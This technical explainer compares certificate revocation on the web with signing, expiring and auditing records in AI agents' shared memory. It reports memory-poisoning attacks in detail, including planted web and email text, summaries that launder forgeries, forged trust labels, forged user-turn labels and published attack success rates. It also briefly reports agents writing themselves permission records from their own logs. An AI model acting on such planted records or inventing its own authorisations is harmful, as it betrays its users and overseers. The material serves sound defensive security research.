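# Lessons from certificate revocation for signing, revoking and auditing AI agents' shared memory

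## Certificates, revocation and agents' shared memory

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party, such as a website. Organisations called certificate authorities (CAs) issue certificates, which browsers use to tell a bank's site from an imitation. Some certificates become unsafe before they expire, and the CA then has to revoke, or withdraw, them. Revocation has worked poorly on the web for three decades.

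AI agents are programs in which a large language model carries out tasks by calling software tools, such as an email client or a payment system. Many agents now keep notes between tasks. Each stored note is a memory record, and a store that several agents read and write is a shared memory. Because attackers can plant false records in a shared memory, researchers propose signing records, revoking bad ones and logging every record, using tools that certificate authorities and browser makers developed for certificates.

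A browser checks a certificate while it opens a connection, and the website replaces the certificate within months. An agent, by contrast, may read a memory record years after another agent wrote it, and may copy its content into new records. This difference affects nearly every other part of the comparison.

### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same value, but changing a single character gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 value, so the hash can stand in for the file.

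A key pair is two numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a document, the owner's software hashes the document and combines the result with the private key to produce the signature. A reader, meaning any program or agent that must decide whether to rely on the document, checks the signature against the document and the public key. The check succeeds only if someone used the matching private key to sign exactly this text.

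A successful check therefore shows that the text is unchanged and that someone with access to the private key signed it. It does not show that the text is true or that the key's owner signed it. If a thief copies the key, the thief's signatures pass the same check, whatever date the thief writes into the document.

### From a root CA to a website

A public key by itself is only a number, and a browser needs to know whose it is. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an explainer from the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, includes a real certificate that ties a public key to a name, revoked.potaroo.net. The certificate also contains a serial number, a start date of 21 April 2026 and an end date of 20 July 2026, followed by the signature of its issuer, one of the signing units of the CA Let's Encrypt.

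The browser then decides whether to trust the issuer by following a chain of certificates. In a chain that Let's Encrypt publishes, an intermediate CA named YE1 signs the website's certificate. Root YE signs YE1's certificate, ISRG Root X2 signs Root YE's, and ISRG Root X1 signs X2's. Makers of browsers and operating systems ship a set of root certificates with their software. The browser follows the chain until it reaches a root it already has, so a browser that has X2 can stop there.

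The levels protect the roots, which are hard to replace. CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that CAs and browser makers agree on, set a root certificate's lifetime at about 8 to 25 years and forbid using its key to sign website certificates. A website certificate issued today may last at most 200 days, and that limit will fall to 47 days in 2029.

### Why a CA withdraws a certificate early

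Sometimes a thief copies a website's private key and can then impersonate the site. Sometimes a CA mistakenly issues a certificate to someone who does not control the domain name. A domain can also change hands, which leaves the previous owner with a valid certificate for it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has a revocation reason code for that last case, which certificate holders should choose when they no longer own all the names in a certificate.

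Under the CA/Browser Forum (2026) rules, a CA must revoke a website's certificate within 24 hours once it has evidence that the key is compromised or that its check that the applicant controlled the domain was unreliable. It has up to five days if the certificate contains inaccurate information, breaks the issuance rules or covers a name that its holder has lost the legal right to use. The limit for an intermediate CA's certificate is seven days, even though its key is more powerful, presumably because revoking it cuts off every website that relies on it.

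Revoking a certificate does not change it. Copies remain on web servers and in caches, and their signatures still verify. As APNIC explains, the certificate authority (CA) adds the serial number to a signed revocation list, and that entry is the only record that nobody should use the certificate. A browser has to learn of the revocation either from the list (CRL) or by asking the CA about that certificate through a protocol called OCSP.

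### Expiry, revocation and distrust

Trust in a certificate can end in three ways, which need different things from the reader and do different amounts of damage.

| | Who ends the trust | What the reader needs | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The CA, when it sets the end date at issue | A correct clock | One certificate |
| Revocation | The CA, at some point after issue | Recent news from the CA | One certificate, and everything beneath it if it belongs to an intermediate CA |
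| Distrust of a CA | The maker of the browser or operating system | A software update | Every certificate that depends on that CA's roots |

Expiry implies no fault, and it works even for a reader that is cut off from the network. Revocation fails if notice of it does not reach the reader. Distrust is the least selective of the three. When a browser maker removes a root from its software, the browser rejects the CA's sound certificates along with the bad ones, and the affected websites have to get new ones from another CA.

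### How agents write, retrieve and summarise memory

A language model works on a limited span of text, its context window, and normally starts a new session without the text of the last one. *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026), a draft submitted to the body that standardises internet protocols, distinguishes this temporary context from persistent memory, which remains available after a request ends.

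Text reaches persistent memory by several routes. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four:

- A message or document tells the agent outright to store something.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save whatever seems relevant.
- When the context window fills up or a session ends, the agent condenses the conversation into a summary and stores that.
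- After a task, the agent writes down the steps as a procedure for next time.

In all but the first, the model's judgment determines what the record contains. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) note in *Hidden in Memory* that some systems instead use a separate memory manager, a program that monitors the conversation and selects what to keep.

Retrieval usually works by similarity. Software turns each record into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. It also turns the agent's question into a vector *q* and computes the cosine of the angle between *q* and each record's vector *m*, which is *q·m* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*m*‖). According to *SMSR* (2026), a paper on defending memory stores, the agent system then adds the *k* records with the highest values to the start of the model's prompt. A browser receives the certificate of the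 one site it is visiting, whereas an agent receives whichever records are most similar to its question. In the usual design, it receives only their text. As Shen, Toyoda and Leung point out in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a record's timestamp and its status as current or revoked are metadata, which do not reach the prompt.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole memory cycle with two equations. Before session *t*, the system retrieves c(t) = ρ(M(t−1), x(t)), where M(t−1) is the memory from the previous session, x(t) is the user's request and ρ is the retrieval method. After the session, it stores M(t) = U(M(t−1), τ(t)), where τ(t) is the transcript and U includes any extracting, merging or linking the system does. Retrieved text influences the transcript, and the transcript is used to update the memory, so content from an old record can pass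 into a new one. A record that an agent writes based on earlier records is a derived record.

Several agents can already work in one memory store at the same time, according to *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, from the AI company Anthropic. *Using agent memory*, Anthropic's documentation for its hosted agents, describes a store as a directory of text files that agents read and edit with ordinary file tools. A store holds up to 2,000 memories, and a session can use up to eight stores. A consolidation job called dreaming condenses scattered content into a new store. The customer can then delete the original, so summaries can outlive the records they came from.

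### Memory poisoning

In a memory poisoning attack, someone places text where an agent will come across it during normal work, such as in a web page, an email or the output of a tool. The agent stores the text, or its own paraphrase, and a later session retrieves it and acts on it. Ordinary prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document steer the model, works only while the document is in the context window. Dash and colleagues stress that memory poisoning needs just one successful write. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers to have outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the "preference" may forward every later invoice too, even after the email has left its context.

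Success rates vary widely by model. Pulipaka and colleagues used attack text refined by automated search to get GPT-5.5 to store false memories in up to 99.8% of attempts and Kimi-K2.6 in 95%. When a later session retrieved such a memory, agents took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of tests across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored false memories much less often, in 15 of 200 attempts aimed at changing agents' actions.

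The memory system matters as well. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems by adding one poisoned passage to a single tool result in an agent's first session, then letting the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. Four of the five stored the poison in some form in nearly every run. The poison caused the attacker's intended behaviour in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the system, and in 9% to 46% once the researchers had tuned the text to each system. It also spread into records that the agent wrote afterwards. Among the sessions that retrieved any poison, 18% to 40% retrieved at least one of these later copies, or 37% to 63% with tuned text. Deleting the original entry may therefore not be enough to clean a store.

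A long harmless history in the store offers some protection, because the poison must compete with it for retrieval. After about 50 earlier conversations, even the tuned poison took effect in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in one system it never did. In the most exposed system, however, 45% of the runs still included at least one harmful action.

An attacker can harm an agent through shared memory without ever interacting with it. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how an item moves from one agent's private memory into the shared store, where another agent retrieves it several rounds later, even though the two never exchanged a message. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists shared stores among the channels through which contamination spreads, along with messages between agents and files they edit together. There is less evidence for this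 spread than for single agents, because Dash and colleagues excluded multi-user stores from their study and Yang and colleagues tested one agent at a time. Anthropic still warns its customers that a successful injection can write malicious content that later sessions read "as trusted memory", and it recommends read-only access when an agent doesn't need to write.

### Running example: forty agents, one memory

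Suppose a company runs forty agents that share 1,000,000 memory records. Each agent has its own key pair and signs every record it writes. Each also holds a keyring, the set of public keys whose signatures it currently accepts. Every keyring contains all forty agents' public keys.

The research agent reads a web page that an attacker has prepared and stores, as record A, a forged bank account number for one of the company's suppliers. The bookkeeping agent later retrieves A while summarising what the company owes, and includes the account number in its summary, record B. The payment agent reads B and sends the money to the attacker. Both signatures are valid, because nobody stole a key and each agent did write the record it signed. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, use the term laundering for the step in which untrusted text goes into a model's summary and comes out as the authentic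 work of a registered writer. If the company finds and deletes A, the forged number remains in B.

Separately, on 1 March, someone copies the research agent's private key. The company discovers the theft on 20 March. By then the research agent has signed 30,000 genuine records with that key, 28,000 before 1 March and 2,000 since. The thief may also have signed records during those nineteen days. The other agents would have accepted them, and the company does not know how many there are.

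A website could recover from such a theft fairly simply. The CA would revoke the certificate, and the site would get a new certificate for a new key pair. No browser would need the old key again, because the connections it served are over. The company can replace its research agent's key just as fast, but the other agents still depend on what the old key signed. In this respect the agent's key is more like a CA's key than a website's. If the company removes the old key from the keyrings, the agents lose all 30,000 genuine records it signed, 3% of the store, even though 28,000 of them predate the theft. The company could leave the key there, but the agents would then go on accepting whatever the thief has signed.

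## Signing a memory record and reading what the signature shows

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025), a paper about attacking agents' memories, ends with an early proposal to sign them. The attack targets DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent that stores its successful tasks and later retrieves similar ones as examples to imitate. The attacker supplies a documentation file containing code, which the agent runs while reading the file. The code builds a memory store of 110 supposed past successes and saves it where later sessions will load it. A hundred of these records describe ordinary good practice. The other ten are tagged "validated" and "safe" but recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as running a script from an unknown website on a file of personal data.

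Srivastava and He then tried twelve routine questions on the agent's retrieval system, which combined the three best matches by wording with the three best by meaning. Of the 48 records it returned, 23 (47.9%) came from the ten poisoned records, which made up only 9% of the store. The experiment measured what the agent retrieved, not what it did next, and the researchers wrote both the questions and the poisoned records.

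Their proposed remedy, Cryptographic Provenance Attestation, gives the agent a private signing key. When the agent has completed a task and its environment has confirmed the result, the agent computes

σ = Sign(H(q ‖ R), K_priv)

where q is the request, R is the account of how the agent carried it out, ‖ means joining two texts end to end, H is a hash function and K_priv is the private key. The agent stores q, R and σ together. At retrieval, it discards every record whose signature fails the check against the public key. The poisoned records would fail, because the attacker's code has no key. Srivastava and He did not build or test the scheme. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, reviewed 50 papers up to March 2026 and found signing still only weakly integrated into research on agent security.

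### The fields a signature has to cover

The formula covers only the request and the account of the work. Anyone who can edit the store can change a field the signature leaves out, and the signature check will still succeed. At least five fields matter for a shared memory.

| Field | What an attacker can do if the signature leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Content | Replace a supplier's account number |
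| Writer | Pass off a note by the research agent as the payment agent's own |
| Time | Pass off last year's price list as today's |
| Sources | Pass off a claim from a web page as one from a signed contract |
| Place in the store | Copy a valid record into another store, or over a newer version of itself |

Unsigned labels offer little protection. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, planted forged records with the source field set to "agent" and the trust field set to "verified". A filter that relied on those fields let the records through.

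Signing a record does not correct a wrong label, so it also matters who fills in the fields. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives this job to a trusted monitor outside the model. The monitor sets a record's origin from the channel through which the text arrived, such as the user's prompt, an authenticated tool or outside content, and never from the text itself. If an agent summarises a web page, the summary inherits the page's low trust. Under this rule, the research agent's record A, with the forged account number, would list a web page as its origin, and the payment agent could refuse to use it for a payment. The time field is less reliable because it comes from the signer's own clock.

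A record's place is the easiest field to forget when signing. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes the same gap within a single conversation, where a check on origin alone does not detect that someone has replayed, reordered or left out genuine user messages. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, built a prototype that stops replays by refusing any record that is more than 300 seconds old or has a one-time number it has already seen. Those rules suit messages, which a program reads once. A memory record has to stay readable for months, so its signature should instead cover the name of the store, the record's identifier and its version number. Even then, last month's version will pass the check if an attacker puts it back in its proper place, unless the reader has another way to learn which version is current.

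### Turning the fields into bytes

A signing program works on a single string of bytes, so software first has to combine the fields. If two different records can produce the same string, a signature on one is also valid for the other. *SMSR* joins the content, a session identifier and a timestamp end to end. Suppose session identifiers vary in length, and two records have the same timestamp:

| Content | Session | Joined text |
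|---|---|---|
| Approve orders up to 5 | 0042 | Approve orders up to 50042 |
| Approve orders up to 500 | 42 | Approve orders up to 50042 |

An attacker who can read the store and add to it could copy the tag from the first record onto the second without knowing any key. Fixed-length identifiers would prevent this, because the reader would know where each field begins. Srivastava and He's formula has the same weakness, but fixed lengths would not help there because the request and the account of the work are both free text.

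The usual fix is to write each field's length in front of it. The first content field above is 22 characters long and the second is 24, so the joined texts would differ from the start. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026), a system that signs changes to memory records, puts the length before the one field whose length varies and gives every other field a fixed number of bytes. Each string it signs also begins with a label for its purpose, so that nobody can reuse the signature for a different purpose. It signs whole numbers instead of decimals because programming languages can represent the same decimal differently.

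The ambiguity can return after the signature check, when software pastes the record into a prompt. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) examined coding agents that flatten a conversation into plain text before summarising it. An attacker can put a line break and a forged user-turn label inside a file, and the flattened text then looks exactly as if the user had typed the next line. A valid signature on the file would not have helped, because the file never changed. The software that builds the prompt has to preserve the boundaries that the signature protected. Leong's list of things the prototype's tests did not attack includes the gap between what a system signs and what it later parses.

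### Who holds the key

The key should never enter the language model's context, because text there can end up in the model's output. Srivastava and He place the key in a secure enclave, a part of the computer isolated from other software. *SMSR* gives it to a separate signing service. In both designs, ordinary code submits the record and receives the signature.

The choice of what that code signs matters as much as where the key is. Srivastava and He's agent would sign only tasks that its environment had confirmed. In the running example, each agent signs everything it writes, so a reader can use the signature to find out which agent to ask about a record, but not to conclude that anyone has vetted it. The code also has to cover every route by which text reaches the model. Leong points out that signing memory records does not protect against forged tool results, which are not memory records.

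### HMAC tags and random sampling

*SMSR* uses an HMAC, a short tag that a program computes by hashing a record together with a secret key K:

τ = HMAC_K(content ‖ session ‖ timestamp)

At retrieval, the system recomputes the tag and drops any record whose stored tag differs. As long as K stays secret, an attacker can do no better than guess, and a guess at a 256-bit tag succeeds with probability at most 2⁻²⁵⁶. This bound covers only strings that the signing service has never tagged, so it doesn't rule out the encoding problem above.

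The experiments used fifteen scenarios at an invented company, in which an attacker planted false policies such as a wrong spending limit. Without any defence, the agent gave the attacker's answer in 93% to 100% of scenarios. The tags cut this to zero when the attacker wrote directly to the database. When the attacker was a legitimate user who planted false records through the agent, the system tagged those records itself, and the attack still succeeded 93% to 100% of the time.

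*SMSR* therefore adds a second component that limits any single record's influence. The system retrieves the *m* best-matching valid records, then several times draws *k* of them at random and has the model answer from those alone. Another model judges each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer that has the most common verdict. It counts verdicts rather than identical answers because correct answers vary in wording, while a planted lie tends to be worded the same each time. A lie that appears in only a minority of the draws can therefore win a vote on wording.

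Take *m* = 20, *k* = 5, five draws and one forged record among the twenty. Each draw includes the forgery with probability 5/20, or ¼. The attacker needs it in at least three of the five draws, so even if the model believes the forgery every time it appears, the attack succeeds with probability at most

10(¼)³(¾)² + 5(¼)⁴(¾) + (¼)⁵ ≈ 10.4%

*SMSR* measured 8.0% in 450 trials. In another test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which wrote the poison into memory itself. The poison was among the retrieved candidates every time, but the defence reduced the attack success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

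The guarantee weakens quickly as forged records accumulate or the store shrinks. With ten genuine records, the attack succeeded in 37.8% of trials with one forgery and 92.7% with three. To hold the bound near 10%, the system has to retrieve about nineteen candidates for every forged one, but a compromised agent in the running example could write hundreds of records on one supplier. The method also needs ten model calls per question instead of one, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%. A simpler check, which compares the agent's answers with and without its memory, did about as well against a single forgery (3.8%) but provides no bound.

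### Shared secrets and public keys

A program checks an HMAC tag by recomputing it with the same key that made it, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. If all forty agents in the running example held K, any of them could have written record A and put "research agent" in the writer field, and the tag would still be valid. After the payment to the attacker, the company could not use the tag to find out which agent to investigate.

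A central service could hold K and do all the tagging and checking. This can work inside one company if the service authenticates each agent that calls it, but the agents then have to trust the service's record of who wrote what. An outside auditor would need the key to check the tags, and could then forge them too. *SMSR* uses a single server key of this kind and leaves to future work systems in which one agent writes to another's memory.

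Public-key signatures avoid the problem, because the other thirty-nine agents can check a signature but cannot produce it. They need little extra storage. An Ed25519 signature, which Saidi uses, takes 64 bytes, against 32 for an HMAC-SHA256 tag, so signatures for all 1,000,000 records would fill 64 megabytes instead of 32. This practice carries over from the web unchanged, since certificate authorities need public-key signatures for the same reason. A CA that shared its signing secret with every browser would let every browser's owner issue certificates.

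HMAC is still a good choice where a single trusted program both writes and reads the records.

### Valid signatures on false records

When a CA checks that an applicant controls a domain name, it does not check whether the applicant is honest. A fraudster who registers a name resembling a bank's can get a valid certificate for it, and browsers will connect securely to the fraudster's site.

A signed memory record has the same limit, as *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) notes. In Leong's experiments, the prototype rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, as its checks guarantee if the code is correct. Leong then had a tool supply a validly signed record containing an instruction to delete files. The agent deleted the files in 31 of the 42 trials in which the system had already granted permission to delete them.

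False records can also arise without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) fed an agent's own action logs back into the history that a model used to write memory records. After three rounds, the model had created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in a run that used neutral text. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, while the share of permitted actions that the agent carried out fell by 14.3 points. The company's agents would have signed all of these permission records correctly.

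### Checking a memory against a log of actions

Karamchandani and colleagues designed an attack that exploits an agent's trust in its own notes. They forge records that contain false claims but no instructions. One example is a note that earlier software has already validated a batch of patient data. An agent that retrieves this note skips the validation.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, tested signing against this attack. They assumed that the attacker had taken over a plugin with permission to write to memory, so the forged records carried valid signatures. Each of their three simulated agents had a safety step to perform: validating the source of a medical record, verifying a claim before answering, or confirming a purchase with the user. An attack succeeded if the agent performed the step with a clean memory and skipped it with a poisoned one. The table gives success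 rates for forgeries that the researchers had reworded to avoid suspicious phrases. It also gives the share of legitimate skips, where the step really had taken place, that each defence allowed.

| Defence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Legitimate skips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 44% | 99–100% |
| Signatures | 99% | 99% | 44% | 98–100% |
| Filter for suspicious wording | 99% | 99% | 43% | 66–67% |
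| Filter for unusual records | 85% | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Always perform the step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Proof-of-Execution Memory | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |

Signing the memory did not change how often the attacks succeeded. Plainly worded forgeries in signed memory succeeded 99% to 100% of the time on every model. Rahman and Kim report that range for all attacks on signed memory, but reworded forgeries succeeded 44% of the time on Llama, with or without signatures. Llama, the smaller model, often missed the hint that the step was already done. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently, but signing would fail with any model because the attacker is assumed to control an authorised writer.

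Rahman and Kim's own remedy ignores the wording of the memory. The code that carries out the agent's actions keeps a separate log, and each time a safety step runs, it adds an entry with the tag

mᵢ = HMAC_k(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ mᵢ₋₁)

where *a* is the action, *x* is the item it concerned, *s* is the step number and mᵢ₋₁ is the tag of the previous entry. Including the previous tag links the entries into a chain, so altering one breaks the links after it. A shared secret is enough here, because the same trusted code writes the log and checks it. When the agent proposes to skip a step for some item, the code verifies the chain and looks for an entry showing that this step ran for this item. If there is none, it runs the step.

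The check blocked all 300 reworded attacks on each model and none of the legitimate skips. It verifies the whole chain each time, so its running time rose from about 1.5 milliseconds with 1,000 log entries to 150 milliseconds with 100,000.

The log protects only decisions that someone has connected to it, so a forged note can still lead to other harmful actions. Log entries also never expire. If a supplier changed banks in June, a confirmation from March would still let the payment agent skip its check in December. The protection fails entirely if an attacker obtains the log's key or can trigger the logged action. Finally, the log helps only with claims about what the agent did. It could show that the payment agent had confirmed a supplier's bank details, but not whether the account number in record A is correct.

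### Retention, authorisation, integrity and truth

Saidi's *MutMem* separates four properties that a reader might expect from a signed memory:

- Retention: the record and its history still exist.
- Authorisation: the party that changed the record had the right to do so.
- Integrity: nobody can alter the record or its history without detection.
- Truth: the record's claim matches the world.

Saidi argues that cryptography can support the first three but cannot establish the last. Saidi tested the system under attack by planting five false passages for each of 100 factual questions. All 500 passed authentication, and the system kept every one.

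A separate classifier then looked for groups of passages from one session that began with the same unusual, question-like wording, and it labelled all 500 "likely poison". The system signs each label and links it to the previous one, so later evidence can reverse a label without erasing it. This helped in the experiment because the first passage of each group looked harmless on arrival, and the classifier went back and labelled it once the others had appeared.

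Saidi then measured the labels' effect by running the same questions with and without them. When retrieval ignored the labels, poison appeared among the top five records for 94 of the 100 questions, and the agent answered 40% of them correctly. When retrieval used the labels, poison appeared for none of the questions and accuracy rose to 65%. Without an attack, accuracy was 71% without the labels and 68% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

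The gain came from the classifier's judgment of the text. The signatures on the labels show who made that judgment and whether it was later altered. It is uncertain how well the classifier would work on other material, because Saidi calibrated it on the same material used in the test. It wrongly labelled only 4 of 18,808 clean records, but an attacker who varied the opening words would probably escape detection. The attacker in the running example would probably escape too, because that attack needed only one record, and the classifier leaves a record marked "unverified" when its suspicious opening appears just once. Nearly all the genuine records carry the same label.

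## Setting how long keys and records stay valid

A signature on a memory record doesn't expire unless someone sets an expiry date. Certificates have always had expiry dates, and browser makers now rely on them to limit damage that revocation often fails to stop.

### Why the web fell back on expiry

Expiry needs only a correct clock, whereas revocation depends on several parties acting in time. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which set the current schedule of certificate lifetimes, calls relying on revocation alone "untenable". It notes that CAs do not always revoke certificates by the deadline, even when everyone knows which ones they must revoke.

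A revocation list is also out of date as soon as a CA publishes it. APNIC reproduces one from Let's Encrypt that a browser could keep using for nine days. Revoking a certificate that lasts less than that changes little. Adam Langley of Google drew this conclusion about fifteen years ago and proposed certificates valid for a few days. The owner would stop renewing a certificate instead of revoking it. Nobody would notice if the CA went offline for six hours.

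Langley added that the private key need not change at each renewal. Keeping the same key saves work but weakens the protection, because certificates are public. A thief who has copied the key can download each renewed certificate from the website and keep impersonating the site until the owner notices the theft. If each renewal uses a new key, the stolen key stops working when its certificate expires, even if nobody has noticed the theft.

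When a key is stolen, its certificate has on average half its life left. If nobody notices the theft, cutting certificate lifetimes from 90 days to 45 shortens the exposure from about 45 days to 23, and a six-day lifetime shortens it to about three. APNIC doubts that the cut to 45 days helps much because attackers now do their damage in minutes, and it is right about quick attacks.

### From 60 months to 47 days

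The first version of the CA/Browser Forum's rules allowed certificates to last 60 months and scheduled a cut to 39. A ballot to cut the limit to about a year failed in 2019, and Apple imposed that limit itself in 2020 (Helme, 2026, *The First Reduction in Their History*). One argument for the ballot was that some CAs had repeatedly backdated certificates to get around rules that applied from a certain date (CA/Browser Forum, 2019), since a backdated certificate does less harm if it expires soon.

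The 2025 ballot passed with votes from 25 of 30 CAs and all four browser makers. The other five CAs abstained. The table combines the ballot's dates, from *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025), with those in Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026).

| From | Longest lifetime any CA may issue | Let's Encrypt's default |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 90 days |
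| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| 16 February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

Since January 2026, Let's Encrypt has also offered every customer certificates that last 160 hours, a little over six days. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* gives unreliable revocation as the reason for the short lifetime. The certificates remain optional, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default. In July 2026, the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days.

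### Renewals and outages

Short lifetimes require automatic renewal, and they leave less time to fix a failed renewal. Certbot, a renewal program from the digital rights group EFF, renews a certificate when a third of its life remains, or when half remains if the certificate lasts less than ten days. That rule gives these figures:

| Lifetime | Renewals a year | Time to repair a failed renewal |
|---|---|---|
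| 90 days | 6 | 30 days |
| 64 days | 9 | 21 days |
| 45 days | 12 | 15 days |
| 160 hours | 110 | 80 hours |

Many websites run older scripts that renew certificates at a fixed interval. Helme points out that a 60-day interval will just about work with 64-day certificates. With 45-day certificates, the site would have no valid certificate for the last 15 days of every cycle. Let's Encrypt advises its customers to search their scripts for the numbers 60, 80 and 83, and to set up alerts for failed renewals. Some sites may never automate. According to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, TWCA, a Taiwanese CA that abstained in 2025, warned that these sites might give up encrypted connections altogether.

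An expired certificate can also block the update needed to fix the problem. In January 2026, Logitech let a certificate expire that its Mac apps needed to start, and customers lost their custom mouse and keyboard settings. The apps' updater depended on the same certificate, so customers had to install a fix by hand to get their settings back (Logitech, 2026).

Firefox had a larger outage on 3 May 2019, when an intermediate certificate used to verify the signatures on all its add-ons expired. Almost every add-on stopped working for millions of users. According to *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019), Mozilla's staff knew the date was coming and had already generated a replacement, but the team that ran the signing servers believed that Firefox ignored expiry dates. Firefox did ignore them for the certificate that directly signed an add-on, but a shared software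 library still checked the expiry date of the intermediate certificate above it.

### Three clocks for a memory record

People keep using an add-on long after it is signed, which makes it more like a memory record than a web connection. Saint-Andre and Miller ask whether it should have been enough for the signature to be valid when the add-on was signed. Apple already follows that rule. *Logitech Certificate Expiration Breaks App* (2026) quotes Apple's documentation, under which Mac software signed before a certificate expired still runs afterwards, but the certificate's owner can't sign anything new with it. Logitech's outage happened because its apps failed an extra check of the company's own, though some news reports blamed macOS.

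A memory needs three separate time limits, whereas a website needs only one expiry date because each connection requires a fresh signature, which the browser checks immediately.

| Clock | What it limits | Reasonable setting for the forty agents |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | How long a key may sign new records | A day |
| Verification | How long readers accept the signatures made in that time | As long as the company keeps the records |
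| Content | How long the record's claim counts as current | Anything from an hour to for ever, depending on the claim |

Suppose the agents in the running example used 90-day keys and rejected expired keys as a browser rejects expired certificates. The research agent writes about 105 records a day, so up to 9,450 genuine records would become unusable on the day a key expired. An agent could also make the opposite mistake and rely on a two-year-old price list because its signature still verifies.

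Short certificate lifetimes also keep revocation lists short on the web, because a CA can drop a revoked certificate from its list once the certificate has expired. Shared memory loses this benefit because its records have to be verifiable for a long time. If a signing key turns out to be stolen, readers of a memory must know about the theft for as long as they hold any record signed with that key.

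Re-signing every record with each new key would keep all the signatures fresh, and a computer could re-sign a million short records with little work. But re-signing would also validate everything in the store, including anything a thief had signed with the old key, and the original signing date would be lost unless the new signature covered it too.

### Sigstore's ten-minute certificates

Sigstore, a service for signing software, separates the first two clocks. Its certificates expire after ten minutes, yet users can check the signatures years later. Sigstore describes the procedure:

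1. The developer logs in with an identity provider and receives a token that confirms who they are.
2. The developer's software generates a new key pair.
3. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's CA, which issues the ten-minute certificate.
4. It signs the program and sends the signature and certificate to a public log called Rekor.

The log adds a signed timestamp to the entry. A browser accepts a certificate if

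start ≤ now ≤ end

whereas a Sigstore user's software checks that

start ≤ time in the log ≤ end

The second test does not use the current date, so a signature that passes today will also pass in ten years. The private key exists only in the computer's memory, and the developer never has to store it. Sigstore contrasts this with certificates that last for years, whose owners have to guard a private key throughout and re-sign all their software before the certificate expires.

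The test is only as reliable as the times recorded in the log. Anyone who could get a false time into the log could make an expired key usable again, so the log needs its own checks, which a later section covers.

A company could build the same thing for its agents, with an internal issuing service in place of Fulcio. Ten-minute certificates would be excessive, because the research agent writes a record about every fourteen minutes and would need a new certificate for nearly every one. With one-day keys, the forty agents would need 14,600 certificates a year, and their keyrings would grow by that number because readers must still be able to verify old records. It is simpler to store each certificate with the records it covers and give readers only the issuing service's public key. That service's private key then needs more protection than any other key, since a thief who copied it could issue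 certificates in any agent's name.

### A 90-day key and a one-day key

In the running example, someone copies the research agent's key on 1 March and the company finds out on 20 March. Suppose the key was new when it was copied, the thief cannot get another, and the thief keeps to the agent's usual 105 records a day to avoid attention.

| | 90-day key | One-day key |
|---|---|---|
| Forged records by 20 March | About 2,000 | About 105 |
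| Forged records if nobody ever notices | About 9,450 | About 105 |
| Most genuine records that depend on one key | About 9,450 | About 105 |

The last row may matter most to the company. It lost 30,000 genuine records when it rejected the stolen key, because it used a single key for everything. With one-day keys, it could reject everything signed on 1 March and ask the research agent to redo that day's work.

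Short validity periods also protect readers that don't learn of the theft. On 20 March the company can tell the issuing service to stop issuing keys to the research agent's old login. These readers will then stop accepting a one-day key within a day, whereas they would accept the 90-day key until 30 May.

The figures for forged records hold only if the thief signs slowly, and a laptop can sign thousands of records in a second. A short key lifetime limits how long a thief can sign, but the store must also cap each agent's daily writes to limit the number of forged records.

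They also assume that readers know when each record was signed. A thief could use the expired one-day key on 15 March to sign a record and write "1 March" in its time field, just as some CAs backdated certificates. Preventing this requires a timestamp from a source other than the signer, such as Sigstore's log.

A one-day key does not stop a thief who can obtain the next one. A thief who still controls the research agent's computer can copy each new key as it arrives, and one who has stolen the agent's login to the issuing service can request their own keys. By 20 March, either thief would hold about twenty keys and could have signed as many records as with the 90-day key. APNIC describes the same problem on the web, where an attacker uses a stolen key to get new certificates for keys of their own, and the owner must persuade the CA to revoke each one. The login therefore needs better protection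 than the daily key, ideally in hardware that can use it without revealing it.

Record A would get through with keys of any length, because it involved no stolen key.

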